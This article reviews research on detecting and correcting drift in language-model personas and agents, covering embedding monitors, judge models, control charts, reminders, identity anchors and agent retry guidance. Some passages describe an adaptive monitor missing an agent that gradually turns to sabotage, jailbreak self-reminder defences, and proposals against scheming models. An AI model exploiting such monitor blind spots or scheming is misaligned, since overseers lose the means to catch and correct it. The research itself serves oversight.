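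Truong and colleagues also ran a search test with two documents and a pair of contrasting queries, each of which should rank a different document first. MPNet got both rankings right 8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model can do worse than guessing by ranking the documents the same way for both queries, as it would if it picked up the topic but missed the "not". Further training on negated and hedged sentences raised the result to 41% but lowered the model's score on ordinary retrieval from 43 to 36.

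Nautilus Compass uses a different embedding model, so these numbers don't carry over exactly. Its subtraction also cancels some of the topic that positive and negative anchors share, but the remaining signal is small, with aligned prompts clustering around +0.06 and deviating ones around −0.05. A school that scored its tutor's replies this way could get similar scores for "I won't tell you the answer" and "I'll tell you the answer".

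### A model as judge

A language model that reads the reply is more likely to notice the "not". Leins and colleagues use four models as judges. After every four turns, each judge reads only those turns, without the persona's instructions, and fills in an 18-item questionnaire on ADHD symptoms. The system averages the four judges' ratings for each item and adds up the averages.

The judges were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.90 for a single judge and 0.97 for the average of all four, where 1 is perfect. They could still be wrong, since all four could share the same mistaken idea of how a student with ADHD talks. The statistic also ignores constant differences between judges, such as one always scoring five points higher than the others. Such a difference is harmless when the trigger uses changes from the start of the same conversation, but with a fixed cut-off, replacing the judge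 could change how often the trigger fires.

Judging is expensive too. Each conversation contained 14 replies from the persona, and the judges filled in 28 questionnaires about them.

An operator who can read the model's activations can also use them to predict failure. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports doing this three steps ahead with an AUC of 0.989, for one fairly small model doing simulated household tasks.

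### Statistics over a whole conversation

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score to detect drift that no single reply shows. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals, and its correlation with human ratings is above 0.82. It is *prefix-monotone*, so it can move in only one direction as the conversation gets longer. This makes it suitable as an alarm, because a few good replies can't cancel earlier drift. But it also means the score can't register recovery, so after a correction the system would have to track how fast the score was changing.

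Factories use *control charts*, which raise an alarm when a measurement lies more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies them to groups of agents that exchange information. In the paper's simulation, five agents answered questions, and some of the correct answers changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents kept up with the changes. An adaptive chart, which recomputed its baseline from the latest 200 steps, mostly avoided false alarms but largely missed an agent that gradually turned to sabotage.

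The uncorrected tutor's scores, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, show how an adaptive chart can miss a slow decline. Suppose the chart uses the last four scores and $k = 2$. Before exercise five, their mean is 5.5 and their standard deviation 1.29, so the lower limit is 2.9 and the next score, 3, raises no alarm. Before exercise six, the limit is 1.9, and the next score, 2, again raises no alarm. The limit and the score both keep falling by one point per exercise, so the tutor reaches 0 without an alarm. With a fixed baseline of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, the limit would stay at 5 and the alarm would come at exercise four.

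A monitor that checks for drift against a baseline has to update that baseline when the user changes the task. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) uses "user intent drift" for dialogues in which the user withdraws or replaces an earlier condition on a database search. A monitor that still used the old request as its baseline would flag a model that correctly follows the new one.

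For agents, simple counts of actions can also work as triggers for correction. In *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), one rule prompts an agent to change direction after 12 exploratory steps in a row, and another prompts it to check its work after three execution steps without a check. With the full set of rules, the success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3% and token use fell by 44%. The success rate was 96.4% for tasks in which a rule fired and 86.8% for the rest. This difference doesn't show that firing helped, because the rest were mostly short tasks, and their failures came before any rule could apply.

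### A controller that never reads the text

A judge model reads the same text that pulls the tutor off course, so a clever user might mislead both. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, keeps the text away from the part that decides. A small model rates each incoming message for intensity $I$, from 0 to 1, and valence $v$, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. A program measures how repetitive the messages are. A controller with fixed rules then works from these three numbers alone. It keeps a running level, which Sharma calls *arousal*:

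$$\text{arousal} \leftarrow \text{clip}(\text{arousal} + g \cdot I \cdot \max(0, -v) - d),$$

where clip keeps the result within bounds. Sharma withholds the constants $g$ and $d$. With invented values of 0.3 and 0.05, a message with $I = 0.8$ and $v = -0.9$ adds 0.166, and a friendly message of any intensity subtracts 0.05.

When arousal is high, or a single message is hostile enough, the controller adds an instruction to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. It also lowers the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. When it detects repetition, the controller instead tells the model to drop the current approach and find a new one. Once the hostility ends, the controller tells the model that the tension is over.

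The first version had no valence input and treated apologies as continued pressure. The current version can miss manipulation written in a warm tone, as Sharma notes. The tutor's student, who politely writes that she just wants the answer, would probably never raise its arousal level.

Sharma tested the controller on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 17 single messages, most of them provocations, and took part in five scripted ten-turn conversations, both with and without the controller. All four models then rated every answer from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive). On the single messages, the controller made answers calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of answering model and rating model, and significantly so in 13. Sharma's pre-registered criterion required all 16. The average improvement ranged from 0.10 points for GPT-5.5, which was already calm, to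 1.48 for Gemini.

The 16 pairings use only four sets of answers, so they are far from 16 independent tests. No humans rated the answers, and the ratings from GPT-5.5 and Grok were within one point of each other on only 72% of them.

It is also unclear how much the trigger contributes. The uncontrolled models had a plain assistant prompt, and Sharma, the founder of Gubernaut Research, has not yet tested a fixed instruction to stay calm. One run during development suggests that such an instruction might account for much of the effect. A software fault stopped valence from reaching the controller, so the hostility trigger never fired, but the run still passed. Sharma attributes that result to the system's calm default instructions, its self-description and a lower temperature.

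### One correct alarm in four

How often an alarm is right depends on how common drift is, as well as on the monitor. In this invented example, 2% of the tutor's turns have drifted. The monitor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 turns, 20 have drifted and the monitor catches 16. It also flags 49 of the other 980, so

$$P(\text{drift} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{16}{16 + 49} \approx 0.25.$$

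About one alarm in four is right, even though the monitor classifies almost 95% of all turns correctly.

Drift can be much more common than that. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 455 of 4,338 turns (10.5%) in conversations with a care assistant. In sessions on physical wellness, the rate rose from 3% in the first tenth to a peak of 38% a little past the middle. The table applies the invented monitor to these rates.

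| Share of turns that have drifted | Correct alarms per 1,000 turns | False alarms per 1,000 turns | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented) | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 3% (start of a wellness session) | 24 | 49 | 33% |
| 10.5% (all care sessions) | 84 | 45 | 65% |
| 38% (peak in wellness sessions) | 304 | 31 | 91% |

If the monitor's error rates stay constant, an alarm in the middle of a wellness session deserves far more trust than one at the start. The table also shows a risk in calibrating on a test set that is half drift, as Wang did. Nautilus Compass classified 84% of its test prompts correctly. If its errors were split evenly between drift and non-drift prompts, then at a drift rate of 2% only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

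When the correction is only a 30-token reminder, it is acceptable for just one in four to follow a drifted turn. The 49 unnecessary reminders add about 1,500 tokens over 1,000 turns. The trigger sends 65 reminders in total, and 16 of them follow drifted turns. Sending one after every tenth turn would take 100 reminders, of which only about two would directly follow a drifted turn if drift was equally likely at every turn. The school could even lower the threshold to catch some of the four drifted turns the monitor misses, though this would cause more false alarms. The main risk is that needless reminders lead the tutor to refuse all help.

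If each alarm instead calls a teacher, who spends five minutes on it, 65 alarms take almost five and a half hours, or about 20 minutes for each drifted turn found. A teacher who finds nothing wrong three times out of four may also start dismissing alarms without reading them. To make three in four alarms correct while still catching 80% of drifted turns, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

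The school could instead have a judge model check each flagged turn before anyone calls the teacher. If the judge confirms 90% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones, about 14 real cases and 5 false alarms remain, so about three in four of the remaining flags are correct. The system would then miss almost 6 of the 20 drifted turns instead of 4. This calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If both are wrong about the same replies, the teacher will get more false alarms.

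## Does reminding a model of its role bring it back?

A needless reminder does the school little harm, but reminders are worth sending only if they change a tutor that has drifted. The most direct evidence comes from Leins and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. DeepSeek also played a friend, who asked short, open questions about lectures, group work and homework. The system prompt described strong ADHD for half the students and moderate ADHD for the other half. The two versions differed only in words of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

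The researchers left a sixth of the conversations uncorrected and tried three kinds of corrective text in the others. In the reminder, after the opening quoted earlier, they tell the model to continue "in a way that naturally reflects these characteristics". For reinjection, they repeat the original prompt, which is about 165 words long.

For the third kind, *behaviour-specific instruction*, a monitor (DeepSeek again) writes a new instruction each time. It receives the persona, the last four messages and a table of the student's ratings, at the start of the conversation and now, on each of the 18 symptoms in the judges' questionnaire. In two to four sentences, it tells the student which symptoms to show more or less of in the present situation. If the student had stopped seeming restless, for example, the monitor could tell it to fidget while describing its homework.

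The model receives each text as a user message that starts with "System:", and the friend never sees this message. It disappears after one reply, so a correction can have a lasting effect only through that reply, which stays in the conversation.

The judges gave ratings after every four turns, at seven *checkpoints*, with scores from 0 to 54. Scheduled corrections came after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6, while triggered corrections could come after any checkpoint from 2 to 6. The researchers tested behaviour-specific instruction only as a triggered correction.

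### An 87% reduction without recovery

The table gives average scores at the first and last checkpoints. The fourth column shows the reduction in the rate of decline after checkpoint 2, which Leins and colleagues estimated with a statistical model. The last column is a simpler calculation that compares each group's total fall with the 19.9 points the uncorrected students lost.

| Correction | First score | Last score | Slower decline after checkpoint 2 | Smaller fall overall |
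|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Reminder, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% | 20% |
| Reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% | 20% |
| Reinjection, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% | 34% |
| Reinjection, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% | 33% |
| Behaviour-specific, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% | 61% |

All five corrections slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The average symptom rating started at about 1.5, midway between "just a little true" and "pretty much true". It fell to 0.4 without correction and to about 1.05 with behaviour-specific instruction.

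The 87% is easy to misread as a measure of recovery. After checkpoint 2, uncorrected students lost 2.39 points per checkpoint and those with behaviour-specific instruction lost 0.32, so the reduction is

$$\frac{2.39 - 0.32}{2.39} \approx 0.87.$$

There are five steps from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 7, so the two groups lost about 12.0 and 1.6 points over that period. Their total losses were 19.9 and 7.7 points, so they lost about 7.9 and 6.1 points before the first correction.

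By this estimate, the students who later received behaviour-specific instruction averaged about 20.5 at checkpoint 2. Recovering 87% of the 6.1 points they had lost would have raised their average to 25.8, but it ended at 18.9. The correction preserved most of the persona that remained at checkpoint 2 but, on average, recovered none of what had already been lost. An operator who wants the starting behaviour would have to intervene before turn 8 or find a stronger correction.

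The final scores also varied widely after scheduled reinjection, with a standard deviation of 10.4, compared with 7.7 at the start and 6.4 at the end of the uncorrected conversations. Some students probably kept much of their persona while others lost nearly all of it, so an operator couldn't rely on getting the average result in any one conversation.

Reinjection slowed the decline by 0.28 points per checkpoint more than the reminder did. The difference was statistically significant across all conversations but not within the strong or moderate persona alone, so Leins and colleagues treat it as tentative. The reminder also helped the moderate persona less, with an estimated benefit of 0.41 to 0.44 points per checkpoint, compared with 0.63 to 0.89 for the strong persona. For the moderate persona, neither version of the reminder differed significantly from no correction. The role of a student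 who "often" loses focus may be easier to restore with a reminder than that of one who "sometimes" does, but the researchers didn't directly test whether the two personas responded differently.

### Between one prompt and the next

The scheduled corrections came in every second interval between checkpoints, so intervals with and without a corrective prompt can be compared. With reinjection, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals with a prompt and fell by 5.19 over those without. With the reminder, it fell by 0.55 points over intervals with a prompt and by 4.77 over those without.

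Part of this contrast comes from the steep drop at the start, which counts as an interval without a prompt. Each conversation had three such intervals, and the falls total 15.6 points for reinjection and 14.3 for the reminder. Even if the first interval accounted for 8 of those points, as it did in the uncorrected conversations, the other two would still average more than 3 points each. The student's behaviour held roughly steady while the prompts continued and declined again when they stopped. Each prompt produced a partial version of the temporary return in the tutor's table of outcomes.

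The true effect of a prompt may be larger and shorter-lived than these figures suggest. The judges gave each stretch a single score covering two replies from the student, and only the first reply had the prompt in its context.

Leins and colleagues then ran another 400 conversations with a denser schedule of five prompts, one after each checkpoint from 2 to 6. At checkpoint 6, where the original schedule had just skipped a prompt, scores were 4.59 points higher with five reinjections than with three, and 3.43 points higher with five reminders than with three. At checkpoint 7, when both schedules had just delivered a prompt, the advantage shrank to 0.3 points for reinjection and 1.3 for the reminder.

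Two extra corrections seem to have made almost no difference to the student by the end. They should have helped if corrected replies served as strong examples for later ones. The small final differences are uncertain because the researchers ran the two schedules separately and report these comparisons only descriptively. But the pattern fits the idea that each prompt mainly affects the reply it accompanies.

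This also helps explain why triggered corrections scored no higher than scheduled ones over the whole period. They did score higher at checkpoints 4 and 6, where the schedule had left a gap, but they needed a median of four reinjections, compared with three for the schedule.

### Coaching to the test

Behaviour-specific instruction did far better than reinjection with fewer interventions, a median of three. It used fewer partly because it worked, since a student that stays near its starting score doesn't trigger another intervention. As suggested earlier, the models may have kept the persona but failed to enact it. If so, the monitor may have succeeded by working out how to show the persona in a particular conversation, such as one about a chemistry lecture.

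The improvement may instead reflect coaching on the test, because the monitor's table listed the 18 questionnaire items that the judges used to score the outcome, along with the target for each. A model playing a student will score higher on the item about losing things if it is told to mention losing its worksheet, whether or not it has become more convincing as a student with ADHD. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

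The instruction also differs from reinjection in that it draws on the recent conversation, on measurements and on a second model's judgement. To find out which of these matters, one could give the monitor the conversation but not the ratings, or score the results with a different ADHD questionnaire that the monitor had never seen. Human raters would also help, because the judges were the same four models that had played the students.

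A student could score perfectly and still be unrealistic. The target is the student's own early behaviour, so if the student starts out as a caricature of ADHD, a successful correction would preserve the caricature. The researchers did not assess how natural the conversations were or whether the corrections made stereotypes worse, and a student that displays symptoms on command could well become less believable.

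### One reminder in a long coding session

The prompts in the ADHD experiment were meant to keep a model in an unusual character. *ContextEcho* studies the opposite case, in which a model drifts from its default assistant character. When asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences. After hours of work as a coding agent, the same model might name Python and praise its instant feedback.

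The researchers collected 57 real sessions from users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied the context at various points and added a question about the model itself to each copy. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the manner of an assistant. For comparison, the model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

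In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding work than after the filler. All 23 received the same transcript, which came from a Claude model, so most were continuing another model's conversation. Newer models varied widely in tests the researchers added in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

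The correction in *ContextEcho*, called the *A-anchor*, is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens. The first user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. The second tells it to answer with one line of code and gives the example of answering a request to list files with `ls`. Each message has a scripted assistant reply. The exchange goes into the context once and stays there.

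The next table gives scores for four Claude models, averaged over twelve points in the session and five questions about coding and the model itself.

| Model | After filler text | After the coding session | After the session and the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |

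The paper describes this as restoring the assistant's manner, but the anchor pushed scores well past the level measured without drift. Sonnet 4.5 had lost 0.64 points to drift and gained 2.17 from the anchor, while Opus 4.1 had lost nothing and still gained 1.84. If the filler score is the reference, the anchor overcorrected all four models. An operator who wants a model to disclaim every preference might be pleased with a score of 3, but that is a change of character, which the operator would have reason to want in a fresh chat too.

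The anchor also supplies some of the answers. One of the five questions asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful, just after the anchor states that the model has no aesthetic preferences. A high score on that question shows that the model can apply a recent statement about itself, but it is weaker evidence that the model's general character has returned.

#### What the placebo could and couldn't do

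Any tidy new exchange might interrupt the habits of a long session, whatever its content. To check this, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions with placebos, which were exchanges in the same format as the anchor but on unrelated topics. One placebo asked for bare unit conversions and gave "2000" as the example answer to a question about converting two kilometres to metres.

The model scored 1.54 without an insertion, 1.90 to 2.16 with the placebos and 2.91 with the anchor. The placebos therefore had some effect, but most of the gain came from the anchor's description of the model. Giving the same instructions both before the session and just before the question worked at least as well (2.99) without an example, though it took about 160 tokens.

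These gains are much larger than the drift they were supposed to correct. The anchor raised Sonnet 5's score by 1.37 points, but the same judge's scores showed an average drift of only 0.17 across all 57 sessions, so most of the gain was not a recovery from drift. Average drift estimates from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so even whether Sonnet 5 had drifted at all depended on the judge.

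The result was different for output format, which some tests restricted to a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the identity statement alone, models followed the format about 30% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 times the normal length. The researchers suspect that the models treated the statement as permission to explain themselves. The example alone raised compliance to about 95% but left answers about the model itself as drifted as before. Only the statement and example together repaired both, so reminding a school's AI tutor to be patient can't be relied on to restore its rule against giving answers.

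The example in the anchor resembles the task in that test, which makes success easier. The researchers therefore tried four formats that the anchor doesn't demonstrate, including a comma-separated table and a list of words in reverse order. Sonnet 5 got the format right in 82.1% of cases without an insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo, a short exchange about converting kilometres. Nearly all its failures were correct answers inside unwanted formatting marks. The anchor's gain of 8.1 percentage points just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.073), and the placebo improved format almost as much as the anchor's reminder of the model's role.

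#### How long the anchor lasted

In one test, the researchers put up to 20 rounds of routine coding talk, such as "run the tests" and "done", between the anchor and the questions. Sonnet 4.5 got the top score on all five questions at every distance. With Sonnet 5 and real session messages, the identity effect was still near the maximum about 100 assistant messages after the anchor. Repeating the anchor every 30 messages made no noticeable difference.

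The format gain faded over the same distance. Right after the insertion, Sonnet 5 got 95.0% of the formats right with the anchor and 97.1% with the placebo. About 100 messages later, it got 85.4% right with the anchor and 81.7% with the placebo. Without an insertion, it got 82.1% right at both points. The anchor's gain over no insertion fell from 13 percentage points to 3, and the placebo's disappeared.

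Restating the session's original goal did poorly on the questions about the model, and its effect faded towards that of inserting nothing. This is weak evidence about goal reminders in general, because a restated goal contains nothing about favourite languages or beautiful code and so was unlikely to change the answers to such questions. It might still have kept the agent on its task, which this test didn't measure.

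The identity effect seems to contradict the ADHD experiment, where the benefit of a prompt was gone within a few turns. Several differences could explain this. The anchor stayed in the context, whereas the ADHD prompts disappeared after one reply. The anchor also pushed the model towards the character it already had from training, while the ADHD prompts pushed it away from that character. The coding models could answer an isolated question by finding the relevant statement in the context and applying it once, but the model playing the student had to stay inattentive in every reply. A next experiment could leave the ADHD persona's reinjected text in the context and test whether the decline still resumed.

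The position of the identity statement made a smaller difference. When the researchers moved it into the system prompt, the four Claude models in the table scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower than with the full anchor in the conversation. The system-prompt version lacked the formatting example, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, but the result is consistent with the idea that text near the question has more influence.

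### Longer corrections for simple rules

If specific instructions help a persona, they might also help a model that has broken a simple rule. Robinette and colleagues tested this in the same experiment where they tested the plain restatement described earlier.

Suppose the rule is to write in capitals, and the model answers a question about colours with "Purple." A correction called "teach" points out that the previous answer was not in capitals, then restates the rule. The longest correction also shows the correct answer, "PURPLE". Two other remedies change the conversation history, either by rewriting the bad reply or by replacing the conversation with a summary.

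The table gives the percentage of compliant answers for the corrections that add text, averaged over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 rounds.

| Correction | Tokens per use | Gemma 7B | Gemma2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.7 | 46.4 |
| Rule restated | 30 | 63.3 | 77.6 |
| Breach explained, rule restated | 50 | 63.1 | 77.0 |
| Breach explained, answer corrected, rule restated | 80 | 53.7 | 73.5 |

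Explaining the mistake made no real difference, and both models did worse when the corrected answer was added than with plain restatement. In Gemma 7B, the longest correction was worse than no correction, mainly because of the rules that forbid certain words or letters. Compliance with those rules in ten-round conversations fell from 60.7% to 44.0%. The researchers attribute the failure of this correction, the wordier one mentioned earlier, to exposure to the forbidden words.

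Simply restating the rule removed most of the effect of length in the larger model, Gemma2 27B. Without correction, it complied in 73.9% of the ten-round conversations but only 31.8% of the fifty-round ones. With the rule restated, it complied in 78.9% and 76.4%. No reminder worked nearly as well with the ADHD persona, probably largely because of the kind of rule involved. "Write in capitals" specifies exactly what to do in any reply. The 165-word persona doesn't specify what an inattentive student would write next, so a tailored instruction can add more.

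We can't tell from this result how long the effect of one restatement lasts, because the program restated the rule after every breach it detected during the four rounds. Some conversations could have received several restatements before the final check. The Gemma models are also several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to current models.

### Interruptions at fixed intervals

Researchers used reminders to defend models against attacks before they used them against drift. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. According to Leins and colleagues' summary of the result, self-reminders tied to the model's identity made it significantly harder to manipulate. A jailbreak can succeed in a single message, so a defence against it doesn't necessarily hold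 up over a long conversation.

Rivasseau (2025), in *LLM Reinforcement in Context*, proposes a version meant for conversations of any length. The system inserts a control text, or *interruption*, after every $t$ tokens. If the system prompt has $s_p$ tokens, each interruption has $s_i$ and the whole context has $l$, then the share of the context made up of instructions is

$$\frac{s}{l} = \frac{s_p}{l} + \frac{s_i}{t}.$$

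A rule stated once makes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows, but repeating it at regular intervals keeps its share roughly constant. In a 100,000-token context, a tutor's 60-token rule makes up 0.06% of the text if it appears once. Repeating it every 1,000 tokens raises the share to about 6% and keeps it there however long the student continues.

Rivasseau infers that interruptions should provide "arbitrarily strong security guarantees", because the operator can choose any share. The paper contains no experiment and leaves testing to later research. Guaranteeing interruptions a share of the text doesn't ensure that the model will attend to them, let alone obey them. The results above are also evidence against quantity being what matters. An 80-token correction did worse than a 30-token one in both Gemma models. In *ContextEcho*, a 30-token identity statement took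 three of the four Claude models to the top score, leaving a 200-token anchor little room to improve on that.

To prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, the same paper suggests inserting interruptions into the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The operator would have to halt the model, add the text and let it continue. Restating a rule can help a model that has lost track of it, but a model that is deliberately hiding its aims presumably knows the rule already, and the paper doesn't explain why repeating it would change the model's behavior.

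#### The price of 100 reminders

Suppose a conversation of 100,000 tokens has one model reply per 1,000 tokens, and the system inserts a correction before each reply. A 30-token reminder adds 3,000 tokens in total if the software deletes it after use. If every copy stays, the model has to process the first one for 100 replies, the second for 99, and so on:

$$30 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 30 \times 5{,}050 = 151{,}500.$$

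The conversation alone requires processing 1,000 × 5,050, or about 5 million, tokens, so the extra tokens add 3%. The table repeats the calculation for other texts. The persona's length in tokens is estimated from its word count.

| Text inserted before each reply | Tokens each | Tokens processed if deleted after use | Tokens processed if every copy stays | Extra, if every copy stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
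| Restated rule | 30 | 3,000 | 151,500 | 3% |
| Explanation and rule | 50 | 5,000 | 252,500 | 5% |
| A-anchor | 78 | 7,800 | 393,900 | 8% |
| Explanation, corrected answer and rule | 80 | 8,000 | 404,000 | 8% |
| ADHD persona | about 220 | 22,000 | 1,111,000 | 22% |

A single anchor placed halfway through would use only 78 tokens per reply for the second half, or 3,900 in all. If its effect lasts as well as it did in the coding sessions, there is no reason to insert a hundred copies.

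Monitoring can easily use more tokens than the reminders. In the ADHD experiment, each of the four judges read every stretch of conversation once. For a 100,000-token conversation, they would read 400,000 tokens in total, plus the questionnaire. That is hard to justify just to decide when to send a 30-token reminder, since sending reminders on a schedule worked equally well. Monitoring makes more sense if the ratings also determine the content of the correction, as they do for behaviour-specific instruction.

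Interruptions use tokens, and Rivasseau warns that they may also make a model concentrate on its rules at the expense of the task. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025), a second paper by Rivasseau, presents the same untested proposal under a new name and adds that increasing the share of control text leaves less of the context for the user's material. If the 220-token persona were inserted before every reply, copies of it would make up almost a fifth of the final context.

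### A reminder in a commercial chatbot

Both papers by Rivasseau cite one product that has used regular reminders, Anthropic's chatbot Claude. According to Rivasseau, Anthropic tested a "long-conversation reminder" in September and October 2025. It appeared every few messages in long conversations, with instructions to stay objective and descriptive and to watch for signs that a user was becoming too emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

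Some users objected strongly. They had spent many messages steering Claude towards a particular personality, and each reminder abruptly returned it to its standard manner, which made the conversation worse for people who wanted a companion. Rivasseau takes their complaints as accidental proof that the reminder works, and argues that safety-critical applications need the same effect that annoyed these users.

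Complaints alone can't support that conclusion, though they do suggest that the reminder noticeably changed Claude's behaviour, at least for the people who complained. They don't show how often this happened, how long the change lasted or whether Claude became any better at spotting emotional dependence. Rivasseau's account relies on a magazine article and a website's advice for countering the reminder, neither of which is a controlled comparison.

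The dispute is also about what counted as drift. The reminder interrupted a legitimate request if Claude had adopted a personality that Anthropic allowed users to choose, but it corrected a real fault if Claude had slid into encouraging a lonely user's dependence. Sending the same text every few messages treats both cases the same way.

Rivasseau recommends fitting the wording to the context, and the second paper suggests a way to do this. The operator would write a database of control sentences in advance, and the software would search it during the conversation for the one that best fits the situation. The lonely user might get a sentence about dependence, and the user with a harmless role-play might get none. The reminder's success would then depend on whether the search finds the right sentence.

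## What happens when retrieved text or memories are added to the context?

Choosing a control sentence by search is a form of retrieved-text injection. The added text can restate the role or give the model new information, such as how a teacher handled a similar request last week.

Suppose the school has stored three notes with their embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The student writes that she just wants the answer to 5x − 4 = 31, and the software computes the embedding (0.8, 0.6) for her message. All the embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity between the message and a note is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The first note's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the message is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

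| Stored note | Embedding | Similarity to the message |
|---|---|---|
| After a test, give students who ask for an answer the full working. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| During practice, respond to a request for the answer with a similar equation. | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Offer a tired student an easier exercise. | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If the software pastes only the closest note into the context, the tutor gets a rule about finished tests and may well reveal the answer. If it pastes the two closest notes, the context also includes the right advice, but the tutor must still infer that the student is practising.

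These scores are invented, but the fault is realistic, because embeddings that overlook a "not" can also overlook a condition. The search also drifts with the conversation if the software uses the student's latest message as the search text. The more she asks for answers, the more notes it finds about giving them. Adding the tutor's original rule to the search text would partly counteract this.

### Notes on a failed attempt

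When an agent fails a task, *AgentTether* diagnoses the failure, puts guidance about the agent's mistakes at the start of a new attempt and supervises that attempt, with up to three retries. A language model writes the guidance, whereas the tutor example retrieves text by similarity. *AgentTether* uses embeddings only to check for drift.

In one banking task, the agent has to deposit a $25 cheque and then close the customer's account. It calls the deposit tool without giving the amount, so the deposit fails and the account can't be closed. The agent then repeats the faulty call.

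To find the cause of such a failure, the system links the steps of the run in a graph by their order and by the data they share. Two detectors look for unusual stretches. One was trained on 21,143 successful runs, mostly on programming and command-line tasks, to recognize what is normal, and the other looks for steps that stand out within the failed run. An analyst model then identifies the decision that went wrong and suggests a fix. The resulting guidance describes the kind of action to change but leaves out exact values, so the agent still has to solve the task. A store called *Repair Memory* records which problems the agent has fixed and which remain, so a later attempt doesn't undo an earlier repair.

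The researchers followed 173 attempts that began with guidance. Just after the guidance was added, 99% of the attempts complied with it. By the fifth tool call, 71% had never broken it, and by the thirteenth, about half had never broken it. The paper treats this as a sign that guidance decays, but an attempt that broke the guidance once was counted as non-compliant from then on, so the compliance rate could never recover. The published figures imply that 6–8% of the attempts still complying broke the guidance at each of the first few steps, and about 4% at each of the next eight. The risk per step did not rise, although the attempts that lasted longest may also have had the easiest guidance to follow.

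#### Four checks during the retry

Even a constant risk of a few per cent per step is a problem in a long task, so the system runs four checks on the retry.

| Check | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Loop | The agent repeats a tool call with identical inputs |
| Intent drift | An action's embedding is too far from that of the goal and guidance |
| Expectation deviation | The agent attempts a destructive action that the guidance doesn't call for, or has not made an expected correction |
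| Structural check | Expected corrections are still missing after five steps and five tool calls, or just before the agent submits its work |

The threshold for intent drift depends on how much damage the action could do. On a scale of dissimilarity, it is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for ordinary ones and 0.55 for looking up information. After a tool call, the system compares the threshold with a moving average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.3. If the average is 0.30 and the next step scores 0.80, the new average is

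$$0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.30 = 0.45.$$

That is enough to flag a destructive action but not an ordinary one. A second score of 0.80 would raise the average to about 0.56, which is enough to flag any action. For high-risk actions, another language model has to confirm the drift before the system intervenes.

The system usually adds the correction to the result of the agent's last tool call. If the agent is about to reply in text and end the task too early, the system inserts an artificial user message and makes the agent continue. It spaces out its corrections and, once the agent has made the expected ones, intervenes only to break loops. It sends at most three structural reminders per run.

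#### More successful retries

The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max on 261 τ-bench tasks in three domains. It failed 123 on the first attempt. The table shows how many of those it completed within three retries.

| Help given with each retry | Retail (26 failed) | Airline (14 failed) | Banking (83 failed) | Total (123 failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 |
| The evaluator's assessment | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
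| The agent's own reflections | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 |
| Diagnosis and guidance | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 |
| Diagnosis, guidance and live checks | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 |

Plain retries rescued 43% of the failed tasks, so the full system's 69% overstates what its text contributed. The guidance rescued 21 more tasks than plain retries, and the live checks rescued another 11. Nearly all of this gain came from banking, where tasks are long and the rules are strict. Neither the evaluator's assessment of the previous failure nor the agent's own account of it helped, so the benefit seems to depend on the content of the added text. The full system also used 13% fewer tokens than plain retries because the agent took fewer steps.

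With GPT-5.4, plain retries rescued 15 of 86 failed banking tasks, guidance rescued 52, and the full system rescued 56. The guidance helped GPT-5.4 even more than it helped the first model, but the live checks helped it less.

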